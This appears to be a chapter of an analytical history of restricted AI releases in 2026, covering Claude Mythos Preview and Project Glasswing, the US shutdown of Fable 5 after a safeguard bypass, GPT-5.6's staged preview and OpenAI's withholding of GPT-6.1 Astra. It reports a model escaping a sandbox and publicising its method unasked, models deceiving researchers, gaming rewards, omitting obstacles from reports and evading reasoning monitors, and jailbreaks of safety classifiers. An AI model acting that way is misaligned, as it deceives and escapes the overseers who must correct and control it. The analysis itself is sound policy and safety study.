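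Anthropic had a better-founded case for restricting Claude Mythos Preview than OpenAI had for withholding GPT-2 in 2019. Zvi Mowshowitz made this comparison in *Claude Mythos*, arguing that the danger was no longer "an amorphous fear". Anthropic could point to specific flaws in specific programs. It also gave the model to people who could repair them, whereas OpenAI's partners could mostly only study the problem.

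Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says in a footnote that the decision to restrict access did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company assesses and limits the most serious risks from its models. Anthropic made a judgement about this model rather than applying a rule, and outsiders can't tell what test result would have led to a general release.

The system card also reports unauthorised actions by earlier versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a sealed-off computer and send a message to a researcher. It did both, then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far but also probably its riskiest in this respect, because a more capable model can do more damage when it goes wrong. Anthropic attributed its decision to restrict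 access largely to the model's hacking skills, and this other risk doesn't seem to have driven it.

### What the tests measured

Anthropic and outside testers compared the model with its predecessors on tasks ranging from practice puzzles to simulated attacks on whole networks.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench: 35 challenges from hacking competitions | Solved all of them in every trial | Not given here, since the test has become too easy |
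| CyberGym: reproduce 1,507 known flaws from a description | 83% | 67% (Opus 4.6) |
| Build exploits from known flaws in the Firefox browser | 181 successes | 2 successes in several hundred attempts (Opus 4.6) |
| Simulated attack on a company network, over 10 hours' work for an expert | Completed | None had completed it |
| Simulated attack on industrial systems | Not completed by an early version | Not given |

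The biggest jump is in the Firefox figures from Anthropic's technical post, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The test left out some of Firefox's layers of protection, Mozilla had already repaired the flaws, and nearly all of the model's 181 successes relied on the same two flaws, so the figures don't mean that it found 181 ways into people's browsers. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, the model still did better than its predecessors.

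The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up in a field already improving rapidly. The model later became the first to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks, though it completed one in only three of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* adds that the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks by itself. This limit is only partly reassuring because many real networks are not well defended.

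### Publicity and the smaller models

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but thought the caution was justified in this case. He cited open-source maintainers who, after months of worthless AI-written reports, had recently begun to receive many accurate ones.

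Those reports also support Schneier's narrower point, because people were producing them before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence and separated the two skills. On an index of about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploit-building, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (margin of error 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which some sceptics considered equal to it, was two or three months ahead of that trend. Some of those sceptics had been looking at results for an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests so easy that both models scored near the top.

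The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. The security start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it among millions of lines of code, so this doesn't show that the small models could have done both. The results from curl, a heavily checked piece of open-source software, are stronger evidence against Anthropic's claim. Several AI tools had already examined the code, and Mythos Preview's five reports contained one real flaw, of low severity. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than those earlier tools had.

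At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI noted that the extra money for searching could explain much of this rise. It concluded that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws probably mostly because it made fewer false reports and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

The objection therefore weakens Anthropic's case for giving defenders the model more than its case for keeping it from attackers. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, say that Anthropic was most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, and that ability did jump. That is a good reason to keep the model from attackers. But defenders could have found many of the same flaws with models already on sale. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's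 scanning product used the public Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly because they were repairing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers.

### Was the model too expensive to release?

A different suspicion is that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve the model to everyone. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* describes this as one of several theories in circulation. Under this theory, the model was too large for the capacity Anthropic had in April, and large new computing deals made the June release of Fable 5 possible.

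The prices fit this theory. After using up their credits, Glasswing participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for Fable 5 two months later. Anthropic included even the cheaper Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks. It planned to charge extra after that, and said it would return the model to subscriptions when capacity allowed.

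A shortage of computing doesn't explain why Anthropic limited participants to security work. If Anthropic had only wanted to ration an expensive model, it could have charged enough to keep demand down instead of giving away up to $100 million of usage. Cost may well have made the decision easier and affected how long the restriction lasted. In April, danger and expense were both reasons to restrict access, so the restriction alone can't show which mattered more.

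### More flaws found than repaired

According to the 22 May update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Anthropic didn't say how many of the flaws its partners found were still unfixed, since publishing details before flaws are fixed would help attackers.

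The figures are better for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. The May counts come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November counts come from the dashboard's current version (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source flaws of all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
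| Share repaired | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of repaired flaws doubled, but the number waiting for a repair tripled. The true number of repairs is probably somewhat higher, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Anthropic has not reported another 30,000 or so possible flaws, most of which nobody outside the company has checked. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design repairs.

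*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) also questioned the quality of the data. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated as of September, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, but the maintainers agreed for only 51.3%. Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 repaired flaws, while its detailed ledger listed 202. Schneier had similarly complained that the company withheld details and asked people to trust it. However, outside security firms have confirmed that 94% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed are real, although that figure includes flaws that someone else had already reported and some that maintainers will never fix.

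The head start was also short. Fable 5 went on general release 63 days after the Glasswing announcement, before the usual 90 days had passed for a flaw reported on the first day. Its safeguards kept most of the hacking ability from the public, so the head start lasted until attackers could get a similar model without safeguards. Given how far open models trail closed ones in cyber ability, that probably gave defenders about half a year. CyberScoop cites a joint report by three security organisations that found defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term because attackers would find flaws faster than anyone could repair them.

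Half a year of repairs is much better than none, especially for the large companies that could fix their own code. For open-source software, Anthropic put most of its money into the part of the work that had become easy. It offered 25 times as much in usage credits as in donations, but the volunteers lacked time. Credits do help, because the model can write repairs as well as find flaws, but somebody still has to check and release each repair. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced another $35 million in credits, partly for patching open-source projects.

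### Who was left out

Anthropic chose the participants and so decided which companies could examine their software with the strongest tool available. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. The original partners included security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, as well as a large bank. Their competitors might reasonably have called this access an unfair advantage.

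Anthropic reasoned that fixing widely used software protects everyone who runs it, including people who never hear of the project. This is a good reason to start with Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. It applies less well to hospitals and town councils, whose weaknesses often lie in their own software or in how they have set up someone else's. Small open-source projects could apply for access through a separate programme, but their maintainers needed time to deal with the results.

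All the named launch partners were American. Ten days after the announcement, Fortune reported that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, thought Mythos's abilities called for urgent international cooperation. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion* lists Samsung, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency among the reported participants.

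The expansion partly addressed the complaint about other countries, but most defenders still lacked access. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The project had about 200 participants, roughly one in a thousand of that number at best.

### OpenAI's verified access

OpenAI made this objection the basis of its own policy. It had started Trusted Access for Cyber in February, two months before Glasswing, and on 14 April it announced an expansion to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. OpenAI argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that nobody should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The danger depends on the user as well as the model, so OpenAI wanted to admit anyone who met clear criteria and to automate as much of the checking as possible.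 Willison (2026), in a piece with the same title as OpenAI's, found the announcement hard to follow but reported that individuals could prove their identity with a photo of a government document.

By May the scheme had three levels, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out.

| Level | For whom | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Everyone | General use, with the standard safeguards |
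| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Most defensive work, such as analysing malicious software and testing repairs |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group protecting critical infrastructure | Authorised attacks on a client's systems to test them |

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests, not to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5. Because it refused less, OpenAI required stronger verification and monitored its use more closely. From June, individuals using OpenAI's most permissive models also had to protect their accounts against phishing, since a criminal who stole a verified account would get the same access as its owner.

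A passport photo confirms a person's identity but not their intentions. Requiring one probably deters some criminals, because OpenAI can trace misuse to a person, but it would do less to stop a spy with a genuine job at a security firm. OpenAI seems to have recognised this, because it vetted people for the top level of access much as Anthropic vetted its partners. The two companies differed mainly at the middle level, where OpenAI gave thousands of people more freedom with a strong model, while Anthropic gave a few dozen organisations a stronger one.

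OpenAI could also give wider access because its model posed less risk. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 was well behind Mythos Preview at building exploits, so the lack of a disaster after GPT-5.5's launch doesn't show that Anthropic could safely have released Mythos Preview in the same way. Anthropic has since moved towards OpenAI's approach. In October it expanded its programme for verified security workers, which at first covered only weaker models, to three levels that include Mythos 5.1, and Glasswing participants moved into the most specialised level.

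### The safeguards that made Fable 5 possible

On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a model like Mythos Preview. On 2 June it said it had not yet developed them. A week later it released Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards it called "robust enough for a general release".

The classifiers that divert some Fable 5 requests to Opus 4.8 cover hacking, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training a competing model on its answers. Anthropic said they extend classifiers it already ran on earlier models, which fits the April plan to start with a weaker model. Anthropic also began storing all traffic to its strongest models for 30 days, including business customers' data, to detect attacks spread over many requests.

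In Anthropic's own tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks when nobody tried to get around them. People outside the company, who were offered rewards, then spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many requests, and didn't find one. In another outside test, the model complied with none of the harmful requests, even when testers could use any of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

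Critics asked why Anthropic would release Fable at all if Mythos was so dangerous. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* discusses this question before turning to the company's economic incentives. Anthropic can answer that it had always planned a general release once the safeguards were ready, but the timing is harder to explain. Safeguards like these take more than a week to build and test, so either Anthropic understated its progress in its statement of 2 June, or it accepted a lower standard than it had seemed to promise. Outsiders can't tell which, because Anthropic had not said in April what result the safeguards had to achieve.

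Anthropic conceded that it probably couldn't prevent every universal jailbreak. It aimed instead to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch an attacker before the damage spread. Only ordinary use by large numbers of people can fully test that approach, and the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 soon after it went on sale.

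## Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, 2026: the government intervenes

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That evening Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, three days after Fable 5's general release. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the first release of its new model, GPT-5.6, to about 20 companies at the request of officials. Developers had made the main decisions about their own models from GPT-2 to Mythos Preview, but in June the US government made them. It had not yet finished writing rules for doing so.

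| 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General release of Fable 5; Mythos 5 goes to a small group | |
| 12 June | Export control directive; shutdown for all customers | |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 returns for some US organisations | Preview for about 20 companies |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for everyone | |
| 9 July | | General availability |

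### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump had signed an executive order on powerful AI models ten days before the shutdown. The White House had postponed a signing ceremony in May over fears for American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, and the final order cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30.

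The text appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability and to set a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would designate a model a "covered frontier model". In the same period, they had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with officials. None of this was due until August, so the text offered little guidance on how to handle Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 in June.

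One clause of the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for releasing a model. Officials therefore can't base a licensing requirement on that section, but a later clause expressly preserves their powers under other laws, such as export control. The R Street Institute, a think tank, called the Fable directive "the mandatory preclearance regime that order disclaimed". That fairly describes the directive's effect, although the Commerce Department doesn't seem to have breached the order's wording.

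### From a phone call to a shutdown

According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release of Fable 5. Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, bypassed some of the model's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a reconstruction of the events, adds that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models, not only Anthropic's.

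The next day, at 1 p.m. Washington time, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic did not, and at 5:21 p.m. it received the directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Willison ran a script that greeted the model about once a minute, and the model stopped answering at 9:59 p.m. (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

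The two sides disagree about what happened in between. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the problem. Both accounts could be roughly true if Anthropic was willing to work on its safeguards but not to withdraw a product within 90 minutes over a finding it considered minor.

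### Why everyone lost access

If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, US export rules treat this as an export to that person's home country, a "deemed export". Lutnick applied this principle to the use of the two models. A French engineer on a temporary visa in California therefore counted the same as one in Paris, and Anthropic's foreign employees were covered too.

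A website can block a country fairly easily by checking where a connection comes from, but that doesn't reveal the user's citizenship. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Anthropic could comply only by cutting off Americans as well.

Chamberlain Hrdlicka, a law firm, found it ironic that Anthropic could have cut off far fewer people if it had collected its users' nationalities. But even a passport check on every account would have left a large gap, because many companies build Claude into their own software, and Anthropic sees the company's account but not the person typing. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that such software can pass on requests from foreign employees or contractors.

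The partial return on 26 June instead relied on a list of named organisations. Lutnick's letter of that day, described in Axios's *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to those organisations, including their foreign employees. Anthropic can check whether an organisation is on the list. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time and kept the restrictions on Fable 5, which had far too many users for such a list.

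It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user receives answers but never the weights or source code. The Commerce Department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department's best reply is probably that a foreign company could collect enough answers to train a competing model on them. But its rules on deemed exports exempt compiled programs, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct their source code.

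Other lawyers were divided. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was on "very shaky legal ground". One company challenged the directive in court on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, which left little time for a ruling.

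### What the bypass produced

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested other models. Its older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration code, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report described.

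By Anthropic's comparison, the bypass added almost no marginal risk, but that comparison covers only the results in the report. It can't show what the same method would have produced on a harder target, where a Mythos-class model can do things that Haiku can't. Sacks's argument was essentially about this possibility. He thought any bypass had to be serious because the safeguards were all that separated a consumer product from what he regarded as a cyberweapon.

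Anthropic replied that the method had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos. It also said that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, had tested Fable 5's original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had shut the model down over its safeguards. If Anthropic described CAISI's view accurately, the department's own specialists thought well of those safeguards.

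The bypass doesn't explain the whole directive either, because the directive also covered Mythos 5. Users of Mythos 5 already had the underlying model with some of the safeguards removed, so they had no need to get around them. Officials seem to have been worried about who had access as well as about the safeguards. They had earlier objected when a foreign telecommunications company with suspected links to China got access to Mythos, and Anthropic says it quickly cut the company off. The Washington Post, which Herrera and Nolan cite, reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

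Other explanations are less well supported. Semafor reported a suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, but *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the basis was unclear and that Anthropic said officials had never raised it. Anthropic was also in court with the Pentagon over its refusal to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, but Sacks denied any connection.

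Anthropic says Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, so outsiders can't tell how much each of these reasons mattered. Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to request the evidence and to ask whether other public models had the same ability and what would persuade him to lift the controls (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, published by Rep. Liccardo's office in 2026). A developer would need the same answers to know how to avoid such an order.

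### Must safeguards stop every bypass?

According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials insisted on safeguards for Fable 5 that nobody could bypass. Many security experts think such safeguards are impossible with current methods. Anthropic made the same point in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and argued that recalling models over narrow bypasses would essentially stop every leading developer from releasing new ones.

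Anthropic's alternative is to judge a bypass by what it lets a user do. Its classifiers block plainly dangerous requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as searching a program for flaws. They also block many requests that are probably harmless but resemble these. Anthropic calls this group a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

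| Bypass | What the user gains |
|---|---|
| Minor | Tasks in the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones |
| Narrow but harmful | One specific dangerous task |
| Universal | A wide range of dangerous tasks |

Anthropic put every bypass of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in the first row. It expects people to find many more bypasses of that kind, as well as some narrow harmful ones.

A ban on all bypasses is impractical, even with a classifier that is excellent by ordinary standards. Anthropic's improved classifier blocks the Amazon method in more than 99% of cases. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Safety would therefore depend largely on noticing the failed attempts and closing the account.

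Anthropic's standard is the more workable of the two, but it is weaker than it first appears. Testers have found no universal bypass, but one may still exist, and the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one before the launch. An attacker may not need one anyway, because a separate narrow bypass for each step of an attack would achieve the same result. Anthropic also assessed its own product using categories it had defined.

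To address that last problem, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of a bypass with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. Its proposal scores a bypass on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. The first criterion measures marginal risk, so the same bypass will score lower as other models improve, even though it could do as much damage as before.

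The government lifted the controls after Anthropic had blocked one known method almost completely and promised closer cooperation. The safeguards were still far from perfect, so officials had either never required perfection or had stopped requiring it, and they published no other standard.

The remedy was also badly matched to the problem. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the United States has neither a trusted process for evaluating such risks nor proportionate measures for dealing with them. O'Brien and colleagues had described several milder measures in 2023, such as restricting one capability. Fable 5 already passed some requests to a weaker model, so Anthropic could have sent all requests about computer security to that model for two weeks and left the rest of the product running. If Anthropic had offered this on the Friday,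 or the government had asked for it, both might have avoided the shutdown.

### What came back on 1 July

Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services and soon afterwards on other companies' cloud platforms. The main change was the new classifier, which Anthropic admitted would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Within days, users were complaining that the model had become worse. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that they found coding tasks more restricted and basic biology questions blocked. Anthropic had trained the new classifier to stop a hacking method, so the biology complaints probably concern safeguards in place since Fable 5's launch. The price also annoyed users. Anthropic planned to let subscribers use up to half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July and to charge extra after that, but later extended the period to 12 July.

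False alarms are a serious problem in security work because a programmer checking their own code for flaws can look much like an attacker checking somebody else's. Defenders who needed more freedom could in principle apply for Mythos 5, but Quartz (2026) reported that only a narrow set of American organisations had regained access by 9 July. Foreign defenders, who had been among the intended beneficiaries of Project Glasswing, waited longest.

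The shutdown alarmed politicians abroad. The British MP Al Carns, quoted by Nolan, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. The French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau called the episode a "wake-up call" about depending on other countries' technology. Their concern strengthens the commercial case for open weights, so an order meant to keep a dangerous ability from foreigners may have increased demand for models that no one can control.

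Anthropic also committed to giving the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, letting officials test the safeguards before release, reporting significant bypasses quickly, and supplying computing power for government research. It asked for binding rules that apply equally to all leading developers, and it repeated its position from the night of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process.

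### GPT-5.6: a request instead of an order

While Fable 5 was still unavailable, the two White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

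Sol was the strongest of GPT-5.6's three versions. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) therefore placed it below "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in the company's rules. OpenAI acknowledged that tests can't cover every use, and gave this as one reason for a phased release. It had also used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal bypasses of its safeguards.

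The preview began on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would have to approve each customer. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that, in practice, OpenAI sent officials a list of names and they responded. CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Sam Altman called the process a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and the company dealt with them. OpenAI released all three versions to the public thirteen days after the preview began.

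OpenAI complied with the request but objected to making such a process the "long-term default". It argued that limited access keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyberdefenders. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in April to give defenders access first, but a list of 20 companies excludes nearly all defenders along with the attackers.

When *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved an OpenAI release, a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted", and said that companies alone decided on releases. But on 13 June, Axios had quoted an administration official as saying that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration.

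The July statement may well be legally correct, since there is no sign that anyone gave OpenAI a binding order. But OpenAI agreed to the preview while its main rival's best public model was still offline under an order from the same government. A company in that position would reasonably doubt that it was free to refuse. Dean Ball, who once advised the Trump administration on AI, called the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules.

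The GPT-5.6 preview was somewhat closer to the June executive order than this criticism suggests. The order provided for early government access and for choosing trusted partners jointly, and OpenAI had been showing officials the model for about a month. But there was no published account of how officials chose the partners, what OpenAI had to fix and when the restriction would end. Neither side seems to have explained what changed during the 13 days, so it is hard to judge whether the restriction made the public release safer.

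Delaying GPT-5.6's public launch was at least much less disruptive than the 18 days of controls on Fable 5. Nobody had yet built GPT-5.6 into their work, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw a product that people had begun to rely on. If a government is going to test a model, this is a strong argument for doing it before release. But US officials had already taken part in testing Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, and the bypass that alarmed them came to light only afterwards.

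### Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023

*Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the June directive as the first government intervention to lead to the suspension of general access to a model. This is wrong unless "general" means worldwide. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, longer than Fable 5 was offline.

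Narrower claims are better supported. Nolan describes the directive as the first US use of export controls to halt access to a commercial model already in wide public use, and Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known US use of such powers against a particular frontier model. It also appears to be the first government order to take a leading model away from users worldwide.

In both cases the government restricted less than the whole service, but the developer found no way to comply except to switch the service off. The Garante's order, however, covered only people in Italy, so OpenAI could block that country and keep serving everyone else. The Garante also published its reasons and, two weeks into the block, a list of required changes. OpenAI added clearer privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to their data being used in training, and ChatGPT returned to Italy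 on 28 April.

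## GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's pause, 2026: models held back by their makers

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October, because the model had acted without permission. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the general release of new frontier models, limited its own staff's use of one model and postponed its next big training run. US officials were behind the June restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, but the companies themselves chose the autumn restrictions, partly to address a danger that exists even when every user is honest.

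### More persistent, less obedient

According to Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, but OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Drawing on the Wall Street Journal's original report, Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model didn't follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. In other respects it had looked like a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, released earlier in September, especially at working without human help.

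The persistence that makes an agent useful can also lead it to bypass safeguards. Suppose an agent is told to finish a sales report but can't access one of the files. A model that gives up easily stops and reports the problem, while a more persistent one looks for another route, such as an older copy in a shared folder or a colleague's saved password. Either route finishes the report, so training that rewards only finished work encourages both. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, describes this problem in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error from rewards. As models become more capable, they get better at gaming the rewards, and they may bypass safety measures if cheating scores higher.

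Safeguards against misuse don't help much when a model oversteps its limits during an ordinary task. A classifier that looks for dangerous requests will allow a request for a sales report, and an identity check only establishes who the user is. The developer has to train the model to stop when it reaches a limit, restrict what it can access, or monitor what it does.

The week before, OpenAI had separately paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions. It said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The pause applied to models still in development, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra was nearly finished when OpenAI held it back from customers.

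### How GPT-6.2 Astra got through

OpenAI called its decision a delay, but Gangwar's description of it as a cancellation proved more accurate. OpenAI's next Astra release was GPT-6.2, on 17 November, and Rojas (2026) names GPT-6 Astra as its predecessor in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. Subscribers to several ChatGPT plans could use GPT-6.2 Astra the same day in ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex, and developers could use it through the API.

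OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite rating its hacking ability "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at this level can find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and build exploits for them without step-by-step direction, given suitable tools and access. The rating allows a release but requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to receive it, and OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen protections against cyber misuse and unauthorised actions. By November, OpenAI had therefore already decided that it could sell such a model.

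OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the safeguards, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI said it had applied its "strongest safeguards yet". After tests showed the models had become easier to jailbreak, it changed which high-risk requests they refuse. It also strengthened its protection against distillation, in which someone trains a competing model on a model's answers, and tightened its internal security against malicious people and the models themselves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after the launch, describes a sequence of protections. Researchers first keep a model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment. OpenAI then tests the model's alignment and monitors it closely while staff use it. When the public gets access, OpenAI adds protections against misuse and misaligned behaviour.

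Security professionals could also apply for a specialised model. OpenAI's 5 November announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, describes it as better at finding and fixing flaws and says that OpenAI trained it to stay within the scope researchers set. A company that uses a model to attack its own network needs that restraint.

The system card's comparisons with GPT-6 Astra are less reassuring about unauthorised action than about misuse.

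| What OpenAI tested | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Most alignment tests | About the same |
| Reporting on its own work | More likely to leave out obstacles it knew about |
| Awareness of being in a test | More signs of it |
| Monitors that read its written reasoning | Better at evading them in some tests |

GPT-6.2 Astra was therefore no better behaved than the model already on sale, and in some ways worse. OpenAI seems to have required a new model to be roughly as well behaved as the last one. GPT-6.1 Astra presumably missed that standard, though Jain gave no scores. Mowshowitz, who considered GPT-6 Astra "pretty misaligned", argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading when models recognise them. Comparing each model with the last also allows behaviour to get slightly worse with every release. OpenAI's reasoning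 about GPT-2 had the same weakness.

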